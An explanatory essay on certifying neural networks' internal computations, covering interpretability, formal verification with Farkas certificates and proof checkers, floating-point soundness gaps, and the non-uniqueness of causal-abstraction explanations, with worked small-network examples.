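# Can the internal computations of neural networks be certified by proofs?

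## What would it mean to certify a network's internal computation?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear operation in between. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs score well on some measure. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this procedure and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

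Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the mechanisms by which a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers usually do this by experiment. They change something inside the network, observe the effect on the output, and draw a conclusion. Certifying that conclusion would require stating it in a formal language and attaching a proof that a computer can check.

One reason to certify a network's internal computation is safety. Tests cover a finite number of inputs, and a deployed system will receive inputs that nobody tested. A proof can cover every input in a stated range. The other reason concerns explanations of how the network works. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify mechanistic explanations, compare them, or combine two of them into a larger one.

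### Inside a network

A neural network computes in layers. A simple layer takes several weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. A standard choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined by ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a single layer could compute anything that a stack of layers could. The numbers each layer computes for a given input are its activations, and a neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. The activations depend on the input, while the weights are fixed after training.

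Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each of them, called the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its own result back. If h is the stream on entering a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between tokens. Each attention head scores how relevant every token is to the current one, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds information from each token in proportion to its weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately, using weighted sums and a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

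Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original input vectors plus everything the components have written so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this view central to the field because it lets an analyst split a computation into separate contributions. Their formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream. For a single fixed input, layer normalisation does little more than multiply the stream by a constant, but that constant differs between inputs, so the operation is harder to leave out of a proof about many inputs.

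A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation should predict the presence of some concept, and changing the activation should change the behaviour associated with that concept. A neuron would qualify if it were active only on the word "blue" and could shift the output towards blue things. Few neurons respond this selectively, and many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

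A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that is said to produce a particular behaviour. In the best-known example, two attention heads together continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers test a proposed circuit by patching, also called ablation. They replace some activations with fixed values or values taken from another run and check whether the behaviour persists, which establishes the result only for the inputs they tried.

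### Proofs, types and certificates

A formal proof is a finite object in which every step follows a stated rule. Logicians often write it as a derivation, a tree of steps that leads from assumptions to a conclusion. Programming languages use similar trees to assign types. A type is a label on a value or component that determines what it can be combined with. A function of type A → B accepts a value of type A and returns one of type B, and a type-checker rejects any program that passes it anything else.

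Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, propositions are types, and a proof of a proposition is a program of the matching type. Wadler (2015), in *Propositions as Types*, illustrates this with the statement that "B and A" implies "A and B". A proof of "B and A" is a pair made of a proof of B and a proof of A, so a proof of the implication is a program that takes any such pair and swaps its halves. A guarantee over all inputs has the form "for every x, P(x)". *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which applies these ideas to the written reasoning of language models, matches such statements to the type of functions that take any x and return a proof of P(x).

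A certificate is a finite object that lets a checker confirm a claim without trusting whoever produced the certificate. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* gives a simple example. A program must decide whether each point in a diagram can be given one of two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If so, the program outputs such a colouring. If not, it outputs a closed loop with an odd number of lines, around which two colours cannot alternate. Either output is easy to check, even if the program that found it is long and full of bugs.

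Proof assistants work the same way. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks each finished proof. According to course notes from MIT (2026), users need to trust this checker but not the search for the proof, whether a person or an AI carries it out.

A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. A sound method may still fail to certify true claims, and a method that certifies nothing is sound. Soundness also doesn't ensure that the certified claim is the one people care about. When a proof might be malicious, the Lean reference manual tells users to write the theorem statement themselves, in a trusted environment, before checking the proof against it.

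### Two networks for one function

A very small example shows how much depends on the statement. Take two networks that receive a single number x:

- Network A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
- Network B computes 2ReLU(x) − x. It carries x forward unchanged, as a residual stream does, and subtracts it at the end.

A and B both compute the absolute value |x|, which is x when x ≥ 0 and −x when x < 0. If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so A returns x + 0 = x and B returns 2x − x = x. If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so A returns 0 + (−x) = −x and B returns 0 − x = −x.

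These proofs are complete and hold for every real number, but they do not distinguish the two mechanisms. No proof about outputs alone could. A and B compute the same function, so any statement that mentions only that function is true of both or false of both. A statement that distinguishes them has to mention an intermediate value. For example, "some intermediate value is 0 whenever x ≥ 0 and equals −x whenever x < 0" is true of A, because its second unit behaves this way, and false of B.

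Patching shows that A and B differ in more than notation, even though B's formula can be turned into A's using the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which holds for every x. The table gives the result of forcing ReLU(x) to zero in each network.

| Input | Output of A and of B | A with ReLU(x) set to 0 | B with ReLU(x) set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The networks give the same output on every input, but their outputs differ when the same intervention is made on their intermediate values. A claim about mechanism must therefore specify which intermediate steps count, because algebra can replace one set of steps with another without changing the network's outputs.

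Larger systems can also behave alike while computing differently. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a network with feedback loops and a chain without them that have the same input–output statistics at a chosen delay. No number of input–output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also compared training runs of one language model that differed only in the random seed. One run carried the answer to a task in a single attention head and another needed five, with accuracies of 99% and 97% respectively. He, Wu and colleagues also call their guarantees certificates, but these are statistical. They limit the probability of asserting a false claim, whereas soundness would rule it out.

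### Outputs, composition and meaning

A certificate could establish a claim about a network's outputs, how its parts combine, or what its representations mean. People easily confuse these three kinds of claim, but each needs different evidence.

A claim about outputs has the form "for every input in the declared domain, the output has property P", where the declared domain is the set of inputs the claim covers. The established field of neural-network verification proves such claims, typically that no small change to a given image alters the label a classifier assigns to it. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), certificates from that field had previously covered only output properties.

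A claim about composition names the parts and the rule that joins them. For network A it would be that the output is the sum of two units, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). An explanation is compositional if the account of the whole follows from the accounts of the parts and how they are joined. Before anyone can prove a claim of this sort about a large model, they need provable facts about single parts, and Zhang and colleagues supply some. They studied two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, which previous researchers had labelled as detectors of repeated words. They asked whether the token that receives most attention stays the same under every small perturbation of the input vectors, up to a fixed size. On 60 test sentences they could certify this for one head every time, and for the other head once. (A missing certificate does not prove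 that the attention shifts, since a sound method can miss true claims.)

The theorem covers the position of the largest attention weight, not the label "repeated words". That label is a claim about meaning, which is much harder to define precisely. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers often read feature labels off a replacement network, a sparse model trained to stand in for part of the original. In their example, the active features for one sentence describe cultivating a pathogen, but after a light paraphrase the active features are about workplace culture. They then compute a sound upper bound on how far the replacement network can differ from the part it replaces, over a set of perturbed inputs.

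This guarantee is real but numerical. Even a bound of zero would show only that two calculations give the same result, not that either one is about pathogens. To prove that, somebody would have to define formally which sentences are about pathogens, and the proof would then be only as good as the definition. This problem doesn't arise for network A, because "the size of x if x is negative, and zero otherwise" is already a formula. Few concepts in ordinary language have one. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts for which people have no natural description.

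### Types for shapes and types for meanings

The word "type" is misleading in the same way, because the types in machine-learning code carry little information. *Encoding architecture algebra* (2024) observes that the major frameworks rely mainly on one catch-all type, the tensor, which is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.

More careful systems track the shape of the array. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (Suwa and Igarashi, 2026) describes types such as Mat p q for a matrix with p rows and q columns. Matrix multiplication takes a Mat p q and a Mat q r and returns a Mat p r. Multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-3 matrix passes the check and yields a 4-by-3 matrix. If the second matrix had six rows, the checker would reject the program before it ran. This catches real bugs that would otherwise often surface only after hours of computation.

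Shape types cannot distinguish values that have the same shape but different content. A transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so a program that mistakenly uses the vector from layer 2 instead of the one from layer 9 passes the shape check. In network A, each hidden unit holds a single number, so both have the same shape type, even though one responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones.

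A type such as "negative part of x" would tell them apart, but it is a claim about the unit, and attaching the label doesn't make it true. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a type can include a condition, so that a value of the type is a number together with a proof that the number meets the condition. A checker can then reject the label if the proof is invalid. Any proposal to describe a network's internals with types should be examined for whether the types come with such proofs or are just names that a researcher has attached.

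### Why learned networks resist

Programmers usually know what each part of their code is for, and someone verifying an ordinary program can start from that knowledge. A trained network comes with no such plan, and it is hard to say what each of its visible parts is for. Sharkey and colleagues report that individual attention heads, like neurons, respond to several kinds of thing at once. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

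The mechanism may also be one that no person would have guessed. For example, a small transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would.

Partial explanations are useful in experiments but especially problematic for proofs. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. An experimenter can still report the pathway found, but a proof covering all inputs must bound everything the missed pathways might add to the residual stream.

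Network size is another obstacle. The method of Zhang and colleagues takes about 45 minutes per sample on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights and is tiny by present standards. It certifies 41% of the attention claims they tested, while a search for counterexamples fails to refute 91%. Beyond the first layer, the method also relies on a sampled estimate of the error, enlarged by a safety factor, so it does not provide a proof there.

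## How far can a machine-checked proof about a network be trusted?

Neural-network verification relies mainly on a program called a verifier, which takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. The verifier searches for a proof that no input in the set produces a forbidden output, or for an input that does. Sometimes it runs out of time before finding either.

### Bounding and splitting

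Ladner and Althoff write the claim as "for every x in X, Φ(x) ∉ S", where Φ is the network, X is the set of inputs and S is the set of forbidden outputs. For an image classifier, X might contain slightly altered copies of a photograph, and S might contain the outputs that would change its label.

Network A, which computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is small enough to verify by hand. Its input set X is the numbers from −1 to 1, and an output y is forbidden if 2y ≥ 3, meaning 1.5 or more. A verifier first bounds each step. Each ReLU returns a number between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range includes forbidden values, so it doesn't show whether the network can produce one. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which no x can cause.

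The verifier can then split on a ReLU. If x ≥ 0, the output is y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the output is y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all of X and neither allows a forbidden output, which completes the proof. Once every ReLU has a fixed case, the network is a linear function, which computers can analyze easily. But N ReLUs have up to 2^N combinations of cases. Verification is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

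Better bounds reduce the need to split. If the input s of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(s) never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph:

ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

For network A this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, without splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current tools combine such linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

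### Errors in verifiers

In that competition, the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The organisers recorded 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one tool, 94 for another, 58 for a third and one for the winner. The tool with 955 was an early prototype, and its author blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, and the organisers recorded no errors for it.

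The real number of errors could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a report of a violation counts only if it comes with a valid counterexample. If a tool wrongly reports that no violation exists, the error stays hidden unless another tool finds a violation. Some benchmarks have known answers for this reason. Ladner and colleagues also set a long-term goal of requiring a proof whenever a tool reports that no violation exists.

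Another solution would be to prove the verifier correct, but this is hard because a mature verifier is a large program built for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends having the verifier output a certificate and proving correct only the much simpler program that checks it.

### Farkas certificates

A violation is easy to certify because anyone can run the offending input through the network and look at the output, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out. Certifying that no violation is possible requires an argument that covers every input.

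Take the case x ≥ 0 in network A. There y = x, so the forbidden condition 2y ≥ 3 becomes −2x ≤ −3. A violation would have to satisfy two inequalities:

- x ≤ 1
- −2x ≤ −3

Multiply the first by 2 and add the second. The left side becomes 0 and the right side becomes −1, which gives 0 ≤ −1. This is false, so no x satisfies both. The multipliers 2 and 1 are a Farkas certificate, named after a theorem by which such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. For a system Av ≤ b, the certificate is a list of multipliers λ with

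λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Finding the multipliers may take a sophisticated solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

A proof about the whole network is a tree. Each branching point records a split on a ReLU, and each leaf holds the multipliers for one case. Network A needs one split and two leaves. In the leaf for x ≤ 0 the inequalities are −x ≤ 1 and 2x ≤ −3, and the multipliers 2 and 1 work again. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such proof trees for the Marabou verifier. The trees can become enormous. A way to produce short proofs for every "impossible" answer would settle a major open problem in complexity theory by showing that NP = coNP.

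Ordinary solvers round their numbers, so a sum that should be exactly 0 may come out slightly off. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (Gokavarapu, 2025) avoids this by writing every multiplier as a fraction and checking it in exact arithmetic. Gokavarapu proves that the checker never accepts a false certificate, and that a system with d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The paper tests the method only on small examples worked by hand.

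One of those examples shows why the check is worth running, because its printed proof of a true claim is wrong. Two hidden units compute z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3/4), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The linear bound gives z₁ ≤ x₁/4 and z₂ ≤ x₂/4. To rule out z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12, Gokavarapu printed a multiplier of 1 for each of these two bounds and for the condition being ruled out, and 0 for x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1. The sum is −x₁/4 − x₂/4 ≤ −7/12. The variables have not cancelled, so the paper's own checker would reject this certificate. Changing the two zeros to 1/4 repairs it, because the sum then becomes the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12.

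### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) replaced it with one written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that supports exact arithmetic.

The checker starts at the top of the proof tree. At each branching point, it confirms that the split matches a ReLU in the problem, then updates the bounds for the two cases. In one case, the ReLU's input is at most 0 and its output is 0; in the other, the input is at least 0 and the output equals the input. At each leaf, the checker uses the stored multipliers to combine the constraints and confirm that they contradict each other.

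Desmartin and colleagues then proved, in Imandra itself, that if the checker accepts a tree, the problem at its root has no solution. The proof works upwards from the leaves, where the Farkas argument applies. At a branching point, any solution must fall into one of the two cases, so if neither case has a solution, the problem that was split has none.

Desmartin and colleagues tried the Imandra checker on proofs about a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32, and it accepted all 456 proofs. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds on average to solve a problem, and the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds to check the proof. Checking is normally faster than solving, and Marabou's own checker took a few hundredths of a second at most. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the Imandra checker is slow because it uses exact arithmetic and simple data structures.

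The theorem also has a narrow scope. Marabou tightens bounds with shortcuts that are key to handling larger problems, but the researchers switched some of them off for the tests because they had not yet proved those sound. Marabou also produces proofs only for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. That excludes the attention layers of a transformer, which use exponentials.

### TorchLean

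The Imandra theorem is about a list of equations and bounds, and someone has to translate the network into that list correctly. Usually, a developer trains a network in the machine-learning library PyTorch, exports it to an exchange format and gives the exported file to a verifier. Each conversion can change what the network computes. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent such changes by defining the network once, inside Lean.

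TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations, each with one mathematical definition. It uses the same graph to run the network, train it and prove things about it. Each array's type includes its shape, which Lean checks. Users can evaluate the graph over the real numbers, intervals, or a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers commonly use.

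George and colleagues prove several general theorems about these graphs. One is that backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change during training, returns the correct derivative for the whole graph if the derivative rule for each operation is correct. Another is that the interval calculation always encloses the true real-number output. They also prove that basic arithmetic in the 32-bit model gives the same result as computing exactly and then rounding, as long as no number overflows.

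The results on actual networks are modest. On 30 robustness problems for a classifier of handwritten digits, TorchLean certified 6, while an external tool running on a graphics processor found sufficient bounds for 13. TorchLean treats the external bounds as guarantees only after Lean replays them. Even those 6 are not fully proved, because the replay used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about. The bit-by-bit model avoids this problem but is much slower. One stage of refining a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this exact 32-bit model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in Python.

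### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers prove claims about a network that computes with real numbers, but deployed networks round after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Working from left to right and rounding down gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. If the terms are reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same weights and input can produce different outputs.

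Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the deployed one. Exact arithmetic in the checker, as in Imandra, doesn't help, because it only makes the proof about the real-number network more reliable. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests using quantized networks instead, which avoid floating-point numbers.

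The same difficulty affects the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of one program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle which are right.

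### The exported model and the specification

Exporting a network can also introduce errors. Some exporters record the operations from a single run, so they miss any branch that the run did not take. TorchLean reduces this risk for networks written in it, but for the digit problems it still relied on a Python script to convert the standard files. Lean's proofs also don't cover the code that runs on graphics processors. George and colleagues warn that a certificate can be valid even if it is for the wrong attention mask, the setting that controls which tokens a transformer can read.

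The specification needs the same care. Until 2026 the competition's specification language had no well-defined syntax, and each team's software interpreted it slightly differently. A new version has a formal grammar and strict types, but a precise specification can still differ from what its author intended.

One benchmark, safeNLP, includes a classifier that detects questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generated variants of each sentence, converted every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also doesn't cover the program that converts sentences into numbers.

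### Scale

The largest networks in recent work have the weakest guarantees:

| Source | Network | Support for an "impossible" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | Image classifier, 138 million weights | Verifier output, no proof required |
| Ladner and colleagues | Two vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 weights | Verifier output, no proof required |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Error estimate with a safety factor |
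| Desmartin and colleagues | Collision avoidance, 137 ReLUs | Proof tree and a proved checker |

The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty, since the size of the input set matters too. For the 138-million-weight classifier, some problems allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 pixel values. The transformer benchmark uses shallow, narrow networks and replaces layer normalisation with a simpler operation. Even on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, the winning verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

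Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same under tiny changes to the input vectors. With a safety factor of 1.5 on their sampled error estimate, the method produced some false certificates. With a factor of 2, it produced none in 450 tests, but the share of certified cases fell from 54% to 40% at one perturbation size.

A claim about every possible text is much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only run the model may, in the worst case, have to try every text up to the chosen length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of eight tokens. Verifying a claim about that many texts requires the set to have some structure that a proof can use.

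### Internal activations

The same certificates can also prove facts about values inside a network. In another of Gokavarapu's examples, a hidden unit receives s = −2x − 1/5, where x lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying −x ≤ 0 by 2 and adding s + 2x ≤ −1/5 gives s ≤ −1/5, so the ReLU outputs 0 for every x in the declared domain. Some researchers use verifiers in a similar way to compare a circuit with the full network.

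The proof contains only numbers and inequalities. As with the "repeated words" heads, it does not cover any label a researcher gives the unit. TorchLean's shape types don't supply the label's meaning either.

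## What makes an explanation of the internals correct?

A verifier can prove that a hidden unit outputs 0 for every input in some range. An explanation is usually a stronger claim, that the network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". Nobody can prove or refute such a claim without a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

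### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition on interventions. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are lists of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are its activations. An alignment gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of activations and a function that translates the group's values into a value of the variable. It ignores any activations left over.

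The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results:

τ(result of intervention i on the network) = result of intervention ω(i) on the algorithm.

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions.

An algorithm receives x, y and z, computes the subtotal S = x + y, and returns S + z. Network C has two hidden units, one holding x + y and the other z, and it outputs their sum. The natural alignment matches S with the first unit. An interchange intervention tests this alignment by running the network on one input, the base, and replacing the unit's value with its value on another input, the source. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), S becomes 9 in the algorithm, which returns 9 + 3 = 12. The first unit also becomes 9 in the network, which outputs 12. The two agree for every base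 and source because both add the base's z to the value supplied by the intervention.

Network D copies x, y and z into three hidden units and adds all three at the end, so no unit holds x + y. But we can also describe the hidden state by the coordinates x + y, x − y and z. To set x + y to 9 while keeping x − y at −1 and z at 3, we change the first two units to 4 and 5. The output is then 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the algorithm fits this network too. In trained networks, researchers look for suitable coordinates with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations.

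A perfect match is rare, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. They can try every case on a small enough domain, but can only sample cases for a language model. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources. They report that their code confirmed the match for all the interventions, which amounts to a proof by enumeration.

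Such a claim is easy to get wrong without a check of this kind. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, a network computes the larger of two positive numbers as half the sum of ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y). The proposed algorithm tests whether x ≥ y, then returns x if so and y otherwise. By their own definition, this algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the network, though they present it as one, with the test's answer aligned to the first two units. Let the base input be (1, 3) and the source input (6, 1). The algorithm takes the answer "yes" from the source and returns the base's x, which is 1. The network takes the values 5 and 0 from the source and returns (5 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The results differ because the two units hold the size of the difference between x and y as well as its sign, and the network's output depends on both.

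### Axioms borrowed from program analysis

Abstract interpretation analyses a program by running it on coarse descriptions of values, such as "positive" or "between 0 and 1", instead of the values themselves. The interval bounds used in neural-network verification are an example. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to explanations. They divide the network into a chain of components and write the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. At each step, an abstraction function α translates activations into the program's symbols, and a concretisation function γ translates symbols back into activations.

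Their four axioms make these demands at every step i:

- Prefix equivalence: after i steps, the network's state, translated into symbols, equals the program's state.
- Component equivalence: if the program starts from the network's own translated state and runs only step i, it arrives at the network's next translated state.
- Prefix replaceability: if the program runs the first i steps and the network finishes from the translated result, the output stays the same.
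- Component replaceability: if the program runs only step i and the network does everything else, the output stays the same.

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For prefix equivalence this means

Pr[αᵢ(tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε,

where tᵢ and hᵢ are the first i steps of the network and of the program.

The prefix conditions are needed because errors accumulate. If each of n steps is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the chain may be wrong on a share nε. With 100 steps and a 1% error in each, the component results alone guarantee nothing about the whole. Palumbo and colleagues also object that interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so it doesn't directly check that the intermediate states correspond.

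### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q" and "q or not r". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

This network seems to solve 2-SAT by brute force, although fast algorithms exist. Its first layer collects the two terms of each clause in one place. There are 32 possible assignments, and 34 hidden neurons in the second layer respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. A high activation in any of these neurons is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable".

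Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. One description lists assignments for each neuron, any of which activates it. The other is a decision tree, which also allows an assignment to make the neuron less active. The table gives the measured errors as upper limits at 95% confidence.

| Part of the network | Internal states differ | Output changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
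| First layer | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Hidden neurons, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Hidden neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Output step | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The simple lists are much worse than the trees at predicting which neurons are active, but slightly better at preserving the output. Anyone who tested only outputs would therefore prefer the lists, even though they describe the internals less accurately.

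Some of the low errors depend on how the researchers translated between activations and symbols. The first-layer error is 0.004% if "p or q" and "q or p" count as the same clause, but 85% if the order matters. For the hidden neurons, α counts an activation above 0.5 as active, but γ sets every active neuron to 2. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons changes the output on up to 25% of formulas with the trees and 13.5% with the lists. Palumbo and colleagues say the amplification is necessary for a reliable interpretation. It also means the replacement test feeds the network stronger signals than the explanation requires.

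The definition of equality had an even larger effect on a published explanation of the network that adds with Fourier transforms. When Palumbo and colleagues treated two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the explanation matched the network on every test input. When they instead compared the second component's values to one decimal place, the error was 100%.

All these figures are estimates from random samples, not proofs. The axioms do define precisely what a proof would have to establish. A certificate for the 2-SAT program would have to show that the same equalities hold for every formula in the declared domain.

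### Any algorithm can fit

Network D shows that a correct fit need not be unique. Another algorithm computes y + z first and then adds x. To test it, we describe the hidden state by the coordinates y + z, y − z and x, and use the same base and source as before. The algorithm takes the subtotal 11 from the source and returns 1 + 11 = 12. In the network, the intervention changes the last two units to 5 and 6, so the output is also 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. This fit is as exact as the one for the algorithm that starts with x + y, but the network adds all three numbers at once and computes neither subtotal.

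Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the change of coordinates to be linear. If any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
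- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each layer's activations identify the input. The map can therefore compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables and store it in its own coordinate. If someone changes that coordinate, the map translates the result back into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

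The theorem does not apply to network C because C discards information. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce hidden values of 3 and 3, but y + z is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. No map can recover y + z from the hidden values, so an algorithm that starts by computing y + z does not fit the network. Transformers are less likely to be exempt. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if it computes with exact real numbers.

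They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using Pythia, a family of language models. In the task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and it has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm records which of the two names is repeated and returns the other. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million weights, never learn the task, but Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with them, using a small invertible neural network as the map. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size, whose weights are random. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these models.

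Alignment accuracy was low, however, when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data, which suggests that the map had memorised the names. Testing on new kinds of input can expose this kind of memorisation. For one algorithm on the task with two pairs, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear map, probably because the map was too small. A perfect map may exist without being learnable.

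### Many circuits in one small network

Ambiguity has other sources besides unrestricted maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively.

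They first searched for circuits and found 85 that each gave the right answer on all the validation data with the rest of the network removed. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations, keeping only labels consistent with the activations. This produced about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their variables. They found 159 placements of these variables with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches contradict one another about what the network computes or where.

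The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These results don't prove that large language models have the same problem, but there is no obvious reason why it would disappear with size.

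### Choosing between explanations

One response is that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps people to predict or control the network. A certificate doesn't need a unique explanation either, since both claims about network D are true and easy to prove. But the certificate would have to include the change of coordinates, because without it the reader cannot tell what has been proved. Even then, it would not justify the claim that the network really adds x and y first.

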